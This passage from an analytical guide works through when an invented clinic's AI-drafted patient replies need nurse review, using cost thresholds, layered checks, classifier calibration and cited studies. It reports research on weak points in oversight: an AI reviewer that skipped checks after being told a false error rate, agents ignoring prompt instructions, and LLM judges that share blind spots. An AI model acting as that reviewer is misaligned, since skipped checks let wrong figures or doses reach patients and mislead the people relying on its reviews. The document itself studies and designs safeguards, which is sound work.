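| A: p 1%, H $5 | **$0.05** | $4.02 | $39.60 | Never | (review never pays) |
| B: p 0.5%, H $400 | **$2.00** | $4.80 | $39.80 | 1.67% | 18% |
| C: p 2%, H $20,000 | $400.00 | $164.00 | **$39.20** | 0.033% | 0.45% |

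For administrative replies, p* is 133%, which is impossible. Even if every draft were harmful, a $4 review would prevent an average loss of only $3. Refusals of care are an exception, and the clinic has already set them apart because the $5 average doesn't apply to them.

Releasing type B replies without review is also the cheapest option. Having nurses read all 62,500 a year would cost $250,000 and prevent $75,000 of harm. Review would be cheaper if H were above about $1,333, which is plausible for a reply that calls an abnormal result normal.

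For type C, the clinic had decided that a nurse must approve every reply about medication or new symptoms. Her review cuts the expected harm from $400 to $160 per draft, but a clinician could write the reply for about $40. On these figures, the clinic shouldn't use the assistant for type C unless reviewers catch more than about 91% of harmful drafts.

That conclusion depends on how often clinicians' own replies are harmful. After a nurse's review, 0.8% of type C replies would still be harmful. The reviewed drafts would be cheaper if more than about 0.62% of clinicians' own replies were harmful. Before giving up on the drafts, the clinic should check this rate by auditing replies its clinicians wrote before it adopted the assistant.

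It might also split medication questions into narrower types. Some questions, such as when to collect a repeat prescription, could have a likelihood of harm well below 0.45%. A nurse could review the drafts for those while a clinician answers the rest.

### When the estimates are uncertain

None of the clinic's inputs is exact, so it should see which changes would alter the decision. For type C:

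| Assumptions | Release | Review | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | $400 | $164 | **$39.20** |
| p is 0.5% | $100 | $44 | **$39.80** |
| H is $6,000 | $120 | $52 | **$39.20** |
| p is 0.5% and H is $6,000 | $30 | **$16** | $39.80 |
| d is 95% | $400 | **$24** | $39.20 |

Release isn't the cheapest choice in any row, so the clinic can be fairly confident that a person must handle type C messages. It can be much less confident about whether that person should review a draft or write the reply.

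Type B is a closer call. A better reviewer wouldn't change the decision, because even a perfect one would prevent only $2 of harm at a cost of $4. But review could be worth its cost without tripling both p and H. A p of 1% and an H of $700 would be enough, and people could reasonably disagree by that much about both estimates.

If review never stops a good draft, the choice between release and review depends on the ratio of H to r, not on their dollar amounts. *DATUM* (2026), which describes a system for spatial reasoning with language models, uses this ratio to test its conclusions. It varies the loss from a missed error between 1 and 200 times the cost of a review and compares each automated method with reviewing everything. The clinic could similarly ask its doctors whether a harmful type B reply is worse than losing 333 reviews, or about 22 hours of a nurse's time. They could debate that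 more easily than whether H is $400 or $1,400.

The clinic can also estimate what a wrong choice would cost. If it releases type B drafts and p turns out to be 2%, it loses 80 cents per draft compared with reviewing them, or $50,000 a year. If H turns out to be $4,000 because a few missed results were cancers, it loses $8 per draft, or $500,000 a year. If the original estimates were right, reviewing everything would waste $175,000 a year. An error in p near the threshold therefore costs fairly little, and the clinic would do better to work on its estimate of H.

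Sometimes it is best to pay for more information before deciding. Suppose the clinic thinks there is an 80% chance that p for type B is 0.2% and a 20% chance that it is 3%. The average, 0.76%, is below the threshold, so the clinic should release the drafts if it has to decide today. But if it knew that p was 3%, it would review them and save $3.20 per draft. Averaged over both possibilities, knowing p is worth about $40,000 a year. A careful audit of 300 drafts at $20 each would cost $6,000 and would probably show which rate is correct, since the clinic should expect to find nine harmful drafts if p is 3% and fewer than one if it is 0.2%.

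*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. Hendrickx and colleagues also treat novelty as a separate reason to decline, which would apply to a question about a drug released last month.

The clinic shouldn't leave this arithmetic to the assistant, either. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight language models to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and told them how accurate such predictions were. Each model could act on its prediction or escalate it to a person. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano switched at about 91%, though neither threshold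 was based on a stated cost.

Telling the models the costs helped some of them. If a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, a model should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time without being told the costs, 64% when told them, and 79% when it could also reason at length. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it almost always chose correctly. Ordinary software can do the same calculation for free if someone supplies the model's accuracy.

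### When there are more drafts than reviewers

The comparison so far assumes that the clinic can pay for as many reviews as it wants. On a given afternoon it has the nurses on duty and no others. It should then rank drafts by the net loss that each minute of review prevents:

(pdH − (1 − p)fb) / minutes

The following three type B drafts are invented examples. Each failed an automatic check and has an impact of $400, and there is no risk that the nurse will wrongly stop it.

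| Draft | p | d | Loss prevented | Minutes | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to a scan that the nurse can't open | 10% | 10% | $4.00 | 4 | $1.00 |
| Long letter about several tests | 6% | 60% | $14.40 | 12 | $1.20 |
| One-line blood count | 3% | 60% | $7.20 | 3 | $2.40 |

If the queue were sorted by risk, the nurse would start with the scan and finish with the blood count, which is the reverse of the right order. Subtracting her pay of $1 a minute from each figure wouldn't change how the figures rank.

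The draft about the scan shouldn't be in the review queue, because a clinician could write the reply for $36, while releasing the draft would cost $40 on average and reviewing it would cost the same. If the clinic runs out of reviewers, it doesn't have to release the remaining drafts, and releasing those of type C would be a very expensive mistake.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ranking in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They calculated the value of reviewing an answer by multiplying the estimated chance that it is wrong by its impact and by how readily a reviewer could fix it, then dividing by the cost of review. They used 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone found almost as many wrong answers as ranking by review value, but the available evidence could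 correct about 43 of them, compared with about 102 under review value. After correction, 88.1% of all the wrong answers remained when ranked by risk and 71.6% when ranked by review value.

The improvement depends partly on how the study scored corrections. It had no human participants and used fixed rules to decide which errors counted as correctable. Park and colleagues gave no credit for stopping a bad answer without repairing it. A nurse who can't fix a draft can still refuse to send it, so for the clinic, d should include drafts she stops as well as those she corrects. Park and colleagues' method also left more of the severe errors in place, because those were often the hardest to fix. One kind, in which an answer overstates how widely a finding applies, never reached a reviewer.

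When reviews differ in length, working down a ranked list only approximates the best choice. Suppose a nurse has ten minutes left. One draft takes six minutes to review, and reviewing it would prevent a loss of $12. Two others take five minutes each and would prevent losses of $9 each. The first has the highest value per minute, but reviewing it leaves too little time for either of the others. Reviewing the other two instead would prevent $18 in losses. Over a whole shift of short reviews, the difference is usually too small to matter.

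Reviewing outputs in a good order can save a lot of work. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a language model to sort the treatments of 136 patients into successive courses. To reduce the remaining error to 5%, clinicians had to review 112 patients in random order, 84 when they started with the patients for whom the model reported the least confidence, and 63 when they used the paper's own ranking. The calculation replaces the model's answer with the clinician's in every reviewed case, so it doesn't account for errors that reviewers miss.

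When review time is scarce, the level of risk that justifies a check also depends on how much work is waiting. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team in which every minute spent on one draft delays all the tasks behind it. As the queue grows, each minute of review delays more work, so a draft must be riskier before checking it seems worthwhile. In one of the paper's examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the reviewer's threshold rises from about 11% to about 33%. Skipping more drafts is a sensible response to the longer queue, but it comes just when more of them need checking.

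An organisation can keep the threshold from drifting in this way. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sets the maximum rate of critical errors and the number of reviews the staff can do, then looks for a threshold that satisfies both. If there isn't one, the system doesn't qualify to run on its own. A clinic that followed this rule on a busy day would hold replies, call in another nurse or switch the assistant off for some messages. Patients would wait longer, which is also a drawback, but the delay would be a deliberate choice.

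Bartolucci and Vivo also show why the average time per task can mislead. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, people review a draft in half an hour, but 15% of the drafts come back later as rework, so the average is 51 minutes. Tasks still wait longer in the queue than they would without AI, unless the manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time. The waits are longer because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. If r covers only the four minutes of reading, the clinic has left out this delay.

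### How long to check

A nurse who reads for longer than four minutes should catch more than 60% of harmful drafts. Lijo models how long a reviewer should go on, using search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. If an error is there and the reviewer keeps looking steadily, with no idea where it is, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

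where κ is the average time needed to find it. The first minutes find the most, and each later one finds less.

In Lijo's model, a draft contains at most one error that matters, with probability p. Repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. After V minutes, the chance that the draft still contains an error is p × e^(−V/κ). One more minute would find that error with a probability of about 1/κ and save c − R minutes, so the minute is worth spending as long as

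p × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ > 1

The reviewer should therefore stop when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to κ/(c − R). In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average (κ), repairing it takes ten (R), and missing it loses ten hours (c), so the stopping point is 5/590, or 0.85%. The drafter's error rate doesn't appear in this formula.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors that escape |
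|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

When the drafter improves from 20% errors to 2%, the reviewer saves over 11 minutes per draft, but just as many errors get through. That number falls only once the drafter is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. An organisation that buys a better model to reduce mistakes may therefore get shorter reviews instead. To reduce mistakes, it could make errors easier to find, for example by showing the prescription beside the draft. Halving κ in this example would halve the share of errors that get through.

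The exact result depends on Koopman's formula. Under other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, the share that gets past review changes gradually as the drafter improves. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, slightly more get past review when the drafter is better.

Under the model, the clinic's four-minute review appears far too short for type C. If four minutes catches 60% of harmful drafts, κ is about 4.4 minutes, and the best review lasts about 20 minutes. That review would catch 99% of harmful drafts and cost about $24 per draft, including the harm from those it misses, which is less than the $39.20 for a clinician's reply. For type B, where the likelihood of harm is 0.5%, even a quick glance would cost more than the harm it prevented.

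The 99% is hard to believe, because the formula assumes that a nurse will find any error if she looks long enough. She may never recognise some errors, such as a drug interaction she doesn't know about. Bartolucci and Vivo allow for errors that no amount of review removes. If a tenth of the harmful type C drafts contained such errors, these alone would cost $40 per draft, more than having a clinician write the reply. The clinic would have to test a 20-minute review before relying on it.

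How long people check also depends on how good they think the drafts are. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Believing errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only 7 minutes. A reviewer who isn't sure should assume the higher error rate.

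Lijo tested this on AI reviewers. One model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs that each contained nine figures from three companies' accounts. Some briefs had one figure deliberately wrong. The model could look up the true figures one at a time. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours, so checking all nine figures would save time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

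In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs had an error. When Lijo told the reviewer this rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes later. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 cases, it described the 3% as unverified but still checked nothing.

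The results fit the prediction that misplaced trust makes work faster and worse, but not the prediction that checking time rises gradually with the error rate. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it looked up either all nine figures or none in 96% of its reviews. The experiment could not test whether escaped errors stay constant as drafts improve, because looking up all nine figures caught every planted error.

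The reviewers were AI models whose instructions stated the time needed for checks and lost to errors, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about nurses. But it does show how a reviewer can reason correctly and still miss a wrong estimate. At an error rate of 3%, a full check would have taken 27 minutes to prevent an expected loss of 18 minutes, so skipping it was the right choice given the reviewer's figures. The clinic could get the same result if it gave an AI reviewer last year's error rate.

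## Arranging rules, classifiers and human review in sequence

Having a nurse review a type B draft costs the clinic $4 and prevents $1.20 of expected harm. Software can compare the same draft with the laboratory's flag for far less than a cent. The clinic should therefore save the nurse's time for questions that software can't settle, and it has to decide which checks each layer of the pipeline handles.

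### The order of the layers

The first layer prevents harmful outputs by limiting what the assistant can do. If the assistant can open only the sender's record, it can't put another patient's details into a reply, so nobody has to check the reply for them. IMDA describes a payroll agent that works this way at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Salaries and bank details stay inside secure hardware, and the agent receives only reference numbers and other harmless information.

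Fixed templates limit the wording of a model's output. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for Amazon Pharmacy in which a language model extracts the core parts of a direction, such as the dose and frequency, and the system assembles them into complete directions. A model that only fills in blanks can still pick the wrong dose, but it can't add its own advice, such as a suggestion to double the dose.

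Next, rules check anything the clinic can state exactly, such as a dose or an appointment time. Guard classifiers and LLM judges then check for problems that can't be written as rules, such as a frightening tone. IMDA similarly prefers fixed rules, especially for riskier actions, and suggests model-based checks for risks that take many forms. Finally, people review drafts that the software can't settle and those whose consequences are too serious to leave to software.

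Rules and judges seem to find different faults. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) tested versions of a marketing assistant before release. On 60 cases, the automatic checks and an LLM judge agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13). The checks caught slow answers and requests sent to the wrong part of the system, which the judge couldn't detect from the text, and the judge caught poor content that the checks missed, so the low agreement doesn't seem to be just a result of one of them being bad.

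If every draft has to pass every check, the order of the checks doesn't change which drafts get through, and running the cheap ones first just saves money. The order matters for safety when a check can release a draft early or change it. A nurse who softens the tone of a reply might accidentally change 5 mg to 50 mg, so the software should check the dose again after she finishes.

The clinic also has to decide what happens when a classifier flags a draft. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* reports tests in which Meta's Llama Guard 3 correctly labelled 96% of harmful requests but only 57% of harmless ones. For IBM's Granite Guardian, the figures were 89% and 92%. At the same error rates, Llama Guard 3 would flag about 108 of the clinic's 250 type B drafts a day and Granite Guardian about 21, although only about one is harmful. Either classifier would block far too many good replies if nobody looked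 at the flagged drafts.

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* proposes adding the classifier's warning to the user's message and then letting the model answer. This avoids refusing harmless requests and adds only 2% to 10% to the response time. However, the safety of the answer then depends on how the model responds to the warning.

### Software rules and prompt instructions

The clinic could tell the assistant never to give a dose that differs from the prescription, or it could have software block any draft that does. The model will often follow the instruction, but nothing forces it to. The software compares the dose in every draft with the prescription in the same way. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls the first method a "Pretty Please" request and advises against relying on it where software could enforce the rule.

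*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models follow such a request. Coding agents received one extra instruction, to put a certain comment under the first line of every Python function they added or changed. They worked on each of 86 tasks three times with each of four wordings of the instruction.

| Model | Lowest compliance | Highest compliance |
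|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.4% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0% | 1.3% |

Wording made a large difference for some models. Where results differed significantly between wordings, "if you add or modify a function" worked less well than a direct order. These percentages don't carry over to medical doses, because the instruction was trivial and a session counted as a failure if the agent missed even one function. Still, a short program could have found every missing comment.

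An instruction also fails if the model lacks the facts it needs to obey. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding an organisation's general rules to the prompt cut violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases, but the agents still couldn't see the particular facts needed to apply the rules. If the clinic told its assistant not to discuss results that the doctor hasn't seen, the assistant would need to know which results those are. Software with access to the record could check whether the doctor has seen a result.

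In *SOCpilot* (2026), language models from two providers proposed responses to computer security incidents, and a program then enforced the written policy on their proposals. The providers' models had broken the policy at different rates, but after the program's check both rates were close to zero. All the violations concerned steps that needed approval. The test never triggered the other kinds of rule, so it provides no evidence about them.

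A rule can also be consistently wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses fixed rules to control agents' tools, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness." It recommends measuring which rules the tests cover, having independent people write scenarios, and using mutation tests, in which testers alter a rule to see whether the other tests detect the change. At the clinic, a scenario could involve a drug that the doctor stopped last week but the record still lists. The dose rule would pass a reply telling the patient to keep taking it.

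Instructions are still worth writing because a model that mostly follows them produces fewer drafts for the software to block, but the clinic shouldn't count them as a check.

### The medication-instruction pipeline

Jerry and colleagues connect these layers in a system that writes medication instructions for patients after a consultation, including patients with cognitive disabilities or low vision. It works in six steps:

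1. **Requirements.** The team records what each group of patients needs, such as plain language or high contrast, and gives each requirement an identifier.
2. **Generation.** A language model fills in a structured layout based on accessible templates.
3. **Automatic checks.** Formulas for Spanish text score its readability. Another measure compares its meaning with the source, and a third tests whether the source supports its facts.
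4. **Escalation.** The system holds the text for a person if a score misses its threshold, if uncertainty is high, or if the text contains a safety-critical passage. A dose that contradicts the medication data or a missing warning also triggers review.
5. **Review.** Medical experts check the facts, accessibility specialists check the presentation, and patients rate how easy the text is to understand. Reviewers can approve the text, reject it or ask for changes, and they record their reasons under the relevant requirement.
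6. **Updates.** The team uses the scores and reasons to change the rules, prompts or thresholds, and keeps a record of each version.

The three checks in step 3 catch different errors. "Take ten tablets" is as easy to read as "take one tablet", and a similarity measure might rate the two as nearly the same, but a comparison with the medication data would reveal the difference. A correct dose in a 60-word sentence would pass that comparison but fail the readability check. Jerry and colleagues treat all these scores as reasons to involve a person, because a good score doesn't prove that a patient will understand the text.

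Recording the reason for each correction under the requirement it relates to makes it much easier to turn repeated corrections into rules. For example, if reviewers keep adding "take with food" to instructions for the same drug, the team can see the pattern and write a rule that inserts the warning. Supervisors also compare how often the system escalates instructions for different groups of patients, and for one drug versus several.

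The weak point is the trigger for safety-critical passages. Almost every medication instruction contains a dose, so if doses count as safety-critical, people will have to review nearly everything. The team has to define the term more narrowly or plan for that workload. Jerry and colleagues report no user study and have yet to test how well the automatic scores match human judgement. Their design is a useful plan for connecting the layers, but it doesn't estimate how many errors would get through.

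### Guardrailed AMIE

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, in which a physician reviews every case but doesn't have to attend the conversation. The Google team adapted AMIE, the company's system for medical conversations, into g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or a recommendation fitted to their case.

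One agent asks about symptoms and medical history, then summarises the answers for the patient to confirm. A second agent checks each reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites it up to three times if necessary. The developers also told the first agent not to give advice, but they thought this was not enough because a worried patient may press for a diagnosis and a helpful model may give one. A third agent writes a medical note and a draft message containing the diagnosis and plan. A physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up.

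The screening agent is the weaker of the two safeguards because it is a prompted language model and can miss advice given during the interview. The other safeguard keeps the proposed diagnosis and plan in the system until the physician releases them.

Vedadi's team tested the system on 60 invented cases played by actors. One comparison group was 20 primary care physicians, most with less than five years' experience, and the other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Both groups interviewed the actors under the same restrictions and wrote the same documents. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done the interviews.

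| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, according to an AI rater | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft messages the reviewing physician accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Cases that independent physicians rated well overall after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

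The first row depends on the distinction between giving advice and conducting the interview, which isn't always clear. For example, g-AMIE told one actor that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which could count as either. A single rater judged each conversation. When three people had earlier labelled 1,309 turns from previous conversations, they agreed on 80% of them.

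Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation in an earlier study. But the physicians' edits failed to improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of g-AMIE's cases, including the 21.7% of cases where they made it worse. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewing physicians and the independent raters may have wanted different things from a medical note. However, the reviewing physicians consistently corrected invented details.

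The comparison probably understates what clinicians can do, because they had no training in this unusual way of working. Many physicians also find it unnatural to take a history without discussing what it might mean. The study is stronger evidence that the arrangement can work than that g-AMIE outperforms clinicians.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic, under different oversight. AMIE could discuss possible diagnoses during the chat, while a physician watched live and could stop the chat if, for example, the advice might cause harm. No physician had to do so, but by the rule of three the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%, and staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care. Live supervision also occupies a physician for the whole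 conversation. Oversight of a third system, Alan Health's chatbot Mo, falls between the two. A general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the conversation.

The invented clinic could use g-AMIE's division of work for messages about new symptoms. The assistant would ask about a patient's rash, and a clinician would give the advice. If this saved 40% of the 20 minutes a clinician spends writing such a reply, the cost per reply would fall from $40 to $24. The clinic would need to test whether it saves that time, because a clinician who doesn't trust the interview will repeat the questions.

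### What the reviewer reads

A nurse who reads a whole reply alongside the patient's message can notice what is missing, such as advice to get urgent help for a swollen face. Reading the whole reply is slow if it is a long letter about several test results and only one sentence is in doubt.

The pipeline can instead point her to that sentence. Jerry and colleagues' system records which sections triggered a review, so the reviewer knows where to look. But she may then overlook errors elsewhere, especially omissions, which leave no passage to highlight. The clinic could use flagged passages for long type B letters that fail one narrow check, and have the nurse read every medication reply in full.

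Some errors are easier to catch before the final text is written. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) argues that agents need oversight of the steps that lead to an output, such as looking up data or handing a task to another agent. Its designs include checkpoints, where the system pauses until a person gives permission or supplies information. IMDA describes a similar arrangement at the bank OCBC, where agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth. People check the system's assessment of the income and financial documents, then approve the final memo. If an agent misread a $40,000 dividend as $400,000, the early check could catch the error before it spread to the totals and conclusions.

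The clinic has a similar problem with drug names. A patient asks about "my water tablet" but takes two drugs that could fit. If the assistant picks the wrong one, the dose rule compares the reply with that drug's prescription and passes it. The reply is consistent, so even a careful nurse could miss the error. It would be safer for the nurse to confirm the drug before the assistant answers, calling the patient if the record doesn't settle it. If ten messages a day were ambiguous and each took half a minute to settle from the record, this would cost $5 a day.

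Pausing for review at every step would slow the pipeline and wear out the nurses. The best place to pause is at a step that a person can check quickly, that later steps depend on, and where an error would be hard to see in the finished text. Confirming the drug meets all these conditions. The nurse still has to read the reply, because the assistant can give bad advice even when it has the right drug.

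### When layers miss the same errors

Suppose the clinic uses two LLM judges, and each misses 10% of harmful drafts. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same draft only 1% of the time (10% of 10%). But the judges may tend to miss the same drafts, in which case more than 1% of harmful drafts will get past both.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If the judges miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful drafts, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

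m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

For two judges that each miss 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times ρ.

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Share that both miss | Drafts missed per 1,000 harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 33 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' errors. With that correlation, the two judges would miss more than three times as many harmful drafts as simple multiplication predicts.

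Using a second judge from another company may not help much. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9% compared with 9.8%), and with another way of reading the activity it was higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%). This can happen if the judge from another family makes more errors overall, even though they are less similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so better judges may be less independent.

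Adding more judges has limited value too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The correction for similar test prompts also applies here, so nine judges count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 90.9% of the time, while independent judges would have done so 99.99% of the time. People disagree about some of these sentences, so not every mismatch is an error, but the clinic shouldn't treat a panel's unanimous judgment as proof that it is correct.

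Combining different kinds of checks is more promising. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* presents the pharmacist's role as central and cites a crossover study by Ong and colleagues, in which a language model and a physician together detected more medication errors than either did alone. But a rule, a judge and a nurse can all pass the same wrong dose if they rely on the same outdated record. Asking the patient to read out the label on the box would add new information. The clinic could also hide the results of the automatic checks until the nurse has read the draft once, so that passing results don't make her less careful.

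The clinic can measure the overlap by sending drafts with known errors through two layers and counting how many both miss. Gorbett and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They give each model two opposite statements, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their example with 100 pairs, two models both accept ten of the false statements, but they also both accept the true statement in only six of those pairs. The method detects only those six, so it gives a minimum for the number of shared errors.

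### When a layer or a reviewer is unavailable

A check needs three possible results: pass, fail and no result. If the software treats a classifier that doesn't respond as a pass, outputs go through unchecked without anyone noticing. IMDA advises refusing an action by default when no reviewer is reachable, and this also applies when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers.

The clinic writes down what should happen in each case:

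| What fails | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| Router | Treats every message as type C |
| Connection to patient records | Holds replies that need a check against the record |
| LLM judge that checks tone | Releases type A and B replies that pass the other checks, and alerts the manager |
| Automatic repair of a draft | Stops after three attempts and has a person write the reply |
| Reviewer | Holds the reply, tells the patient when to expect an answer, and gives a number to call |
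| Log | Stops sending replies written by the assistant |

The third row is an exception to refusing by default. A missing tone check could let through an unfriendly reply about parking, but patients would probably rather get that than wait a day. The limit on repairs resembles one at Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in IMDA's framework, whose agent answers security questionnaires. If an answer still fails the checks after three rounds of revision, the system ends the run.

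Sending every failure to a person can overwhelm the reviewers. Naito (2026) states in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of outputs times the review time for each must not exceed the time reviewers have. If the clinic lost its connection to the laboratory for a day, nurses would need almost 17 hours to review all 250 type B drafts at four minutes each. With five hours available, they could review 75. To clear the whole queue in that time, they would have to skip some drafts or rush them all.

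The clinic should hold the remaining 175 drafts and send those patients a fixed message that doesn't depend on the model. Before launch, it can switch off each layer in a test system and check that the system holds the right drafts and sends the fixed message, and that somebody answers calls to the phone number in it.

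## Setting the thresholds that send an output to a person

A guard classifier or LLM judge often returns a score, and the clinic must decide which scores send a draft to a nurse. A round number such as 0.5 means little as a threshold until the clinic knows how often drafts with that score turn out to be harmful and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### From a score to a decision

The clinic starts by running its classifier on past type B drafts, which explain routine test results, and having nurses label each draft as harmful or not. These are invented results for 10,000 drafts, or 40 days' worth:

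| Score | Drafts | Harmful | Share harmful | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 40 | 10 | 25% | Withhold |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 150 | 18 | 12% | Review |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 348 | 12 | 3.4% | Review |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | Release |
| Below 0.3 | 8,462 | 5 | 0.06% | Release |

Only a quarter of the drafts that score above 0.9 are harmful, so the scores aren't probabilities. Predicted probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. The simplest way to calibrate the scores is to replace each one with the share of drafts in its band that are harmful.

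The clinic can then compare that share with the thresholds it worked out from its costs. For type B, review is cheaper than release when the share is above the break-even probability p* of 1.67%, and withholding is cheaper than review when it is above 18%.

The top band has so few drafts that its true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 40%, so the clinic can't be sure that withholding them is the right choice. But if the rate were 14%, withholding would waste only about $8 on one draft a day.

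Labelling is the most expensive part. Carefully labelling all 10,000 drafts at $20 each would cost $200,000. The clinic could instead label the 538 drafts that scored 0.5 or more and a random 300 of the rest, for about $17,000. If the nurses found nothing harmful among those 300, the rule of three would put the rate of harmful drafts below 1%, which is low enough to justify releasing low-scoring drafts. But the clinic still wouldn't know how many harmful drafts the classifier misses. If 1% of the 9,462 low-scoring drafts were harmful, that would be about 95 drafts, and the classifier would have found only 40 of the 135 harmful drafts.

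### What reviewing the flagged drafts saves

Suppose the clinic ignores the top band for now and simply flags every draft that scores 0.5 or more. Three figures describe how well this works:

- Sensitivity is the share of harmful drafts that the classifier flags. Here it is 40 out of 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of good drafts that it flags, here 498 out of 9,950, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged drafts that are harmful, here 40 out of 538, or 7.4%.

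On an average day, 1.25 of the 250 type B drafts are harmful. The classifier flags one of those and about 12.4 good drafts, so a nurse reads about 13.4. She catches 60% of the harmful drafts she reads, as before.

| Policy | Drafts reviewed per day | Harmful replies sent | Cost of review | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 1.25 | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Review flagged drafts | 13.4 | 0.65 | $54 | $260 | $314 |
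| Review everything | 250 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |

Releasing every type B draft was the cheapest policy without a classifier, but with one, reviewing the flagged drafts saves about $186 a day, or $46,500 a year. Reviewing the other 237 drafts as well would prevent another 0.15 harmful replies a day, at a cost of about $6,300 each. Withholding the drafts that score above 0.9 would reduce the total daily cost to about $300.

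The precision of 7.4% is low mostly because harmful drafts are rare, not because the classifier is bad. On a test set in which half the drafts were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 94%. A supplier could honestly advertise 94% even though the clinic would see twelve false alarms for every harmful draft flagged.

Precision also falls when the assistant writes fewer harmful drafts. If a new model wrote only one harmful draft in 1,000, the precision of the flags would drop to 1.6%, just below p*, and reviewing every flagged draft would no longer be worthwhile.

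A band of scores is worth reviewing only if the harm rate within that band is above p*. Average precision across all flagged drafts can make a threshold that is too low look acceptable, because the riskier drafts raise the average. If the clinic flagged everything above 0.3, precision would be 2.9%, which is still above p*. But only 0.5% of the 25 drafts a day this would add are harmful, so reviewing them would cost $100 and prevent $30 of harm.

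### Why a harm score needs an impact

A classifier that scores the chance of harm doesn't usually take into account how much harm there would be. Suppose one equally good classifier flagged 80% of harmful drafts and 5% of good ones in both type B and type C, which covers medication and new symptoms. The costs per draft would be:

| Draft | Likelihood of harm | Release | Review | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
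| Type B, not flagged | 0.1% | **$0.42** | $4.17 | $39.96 |
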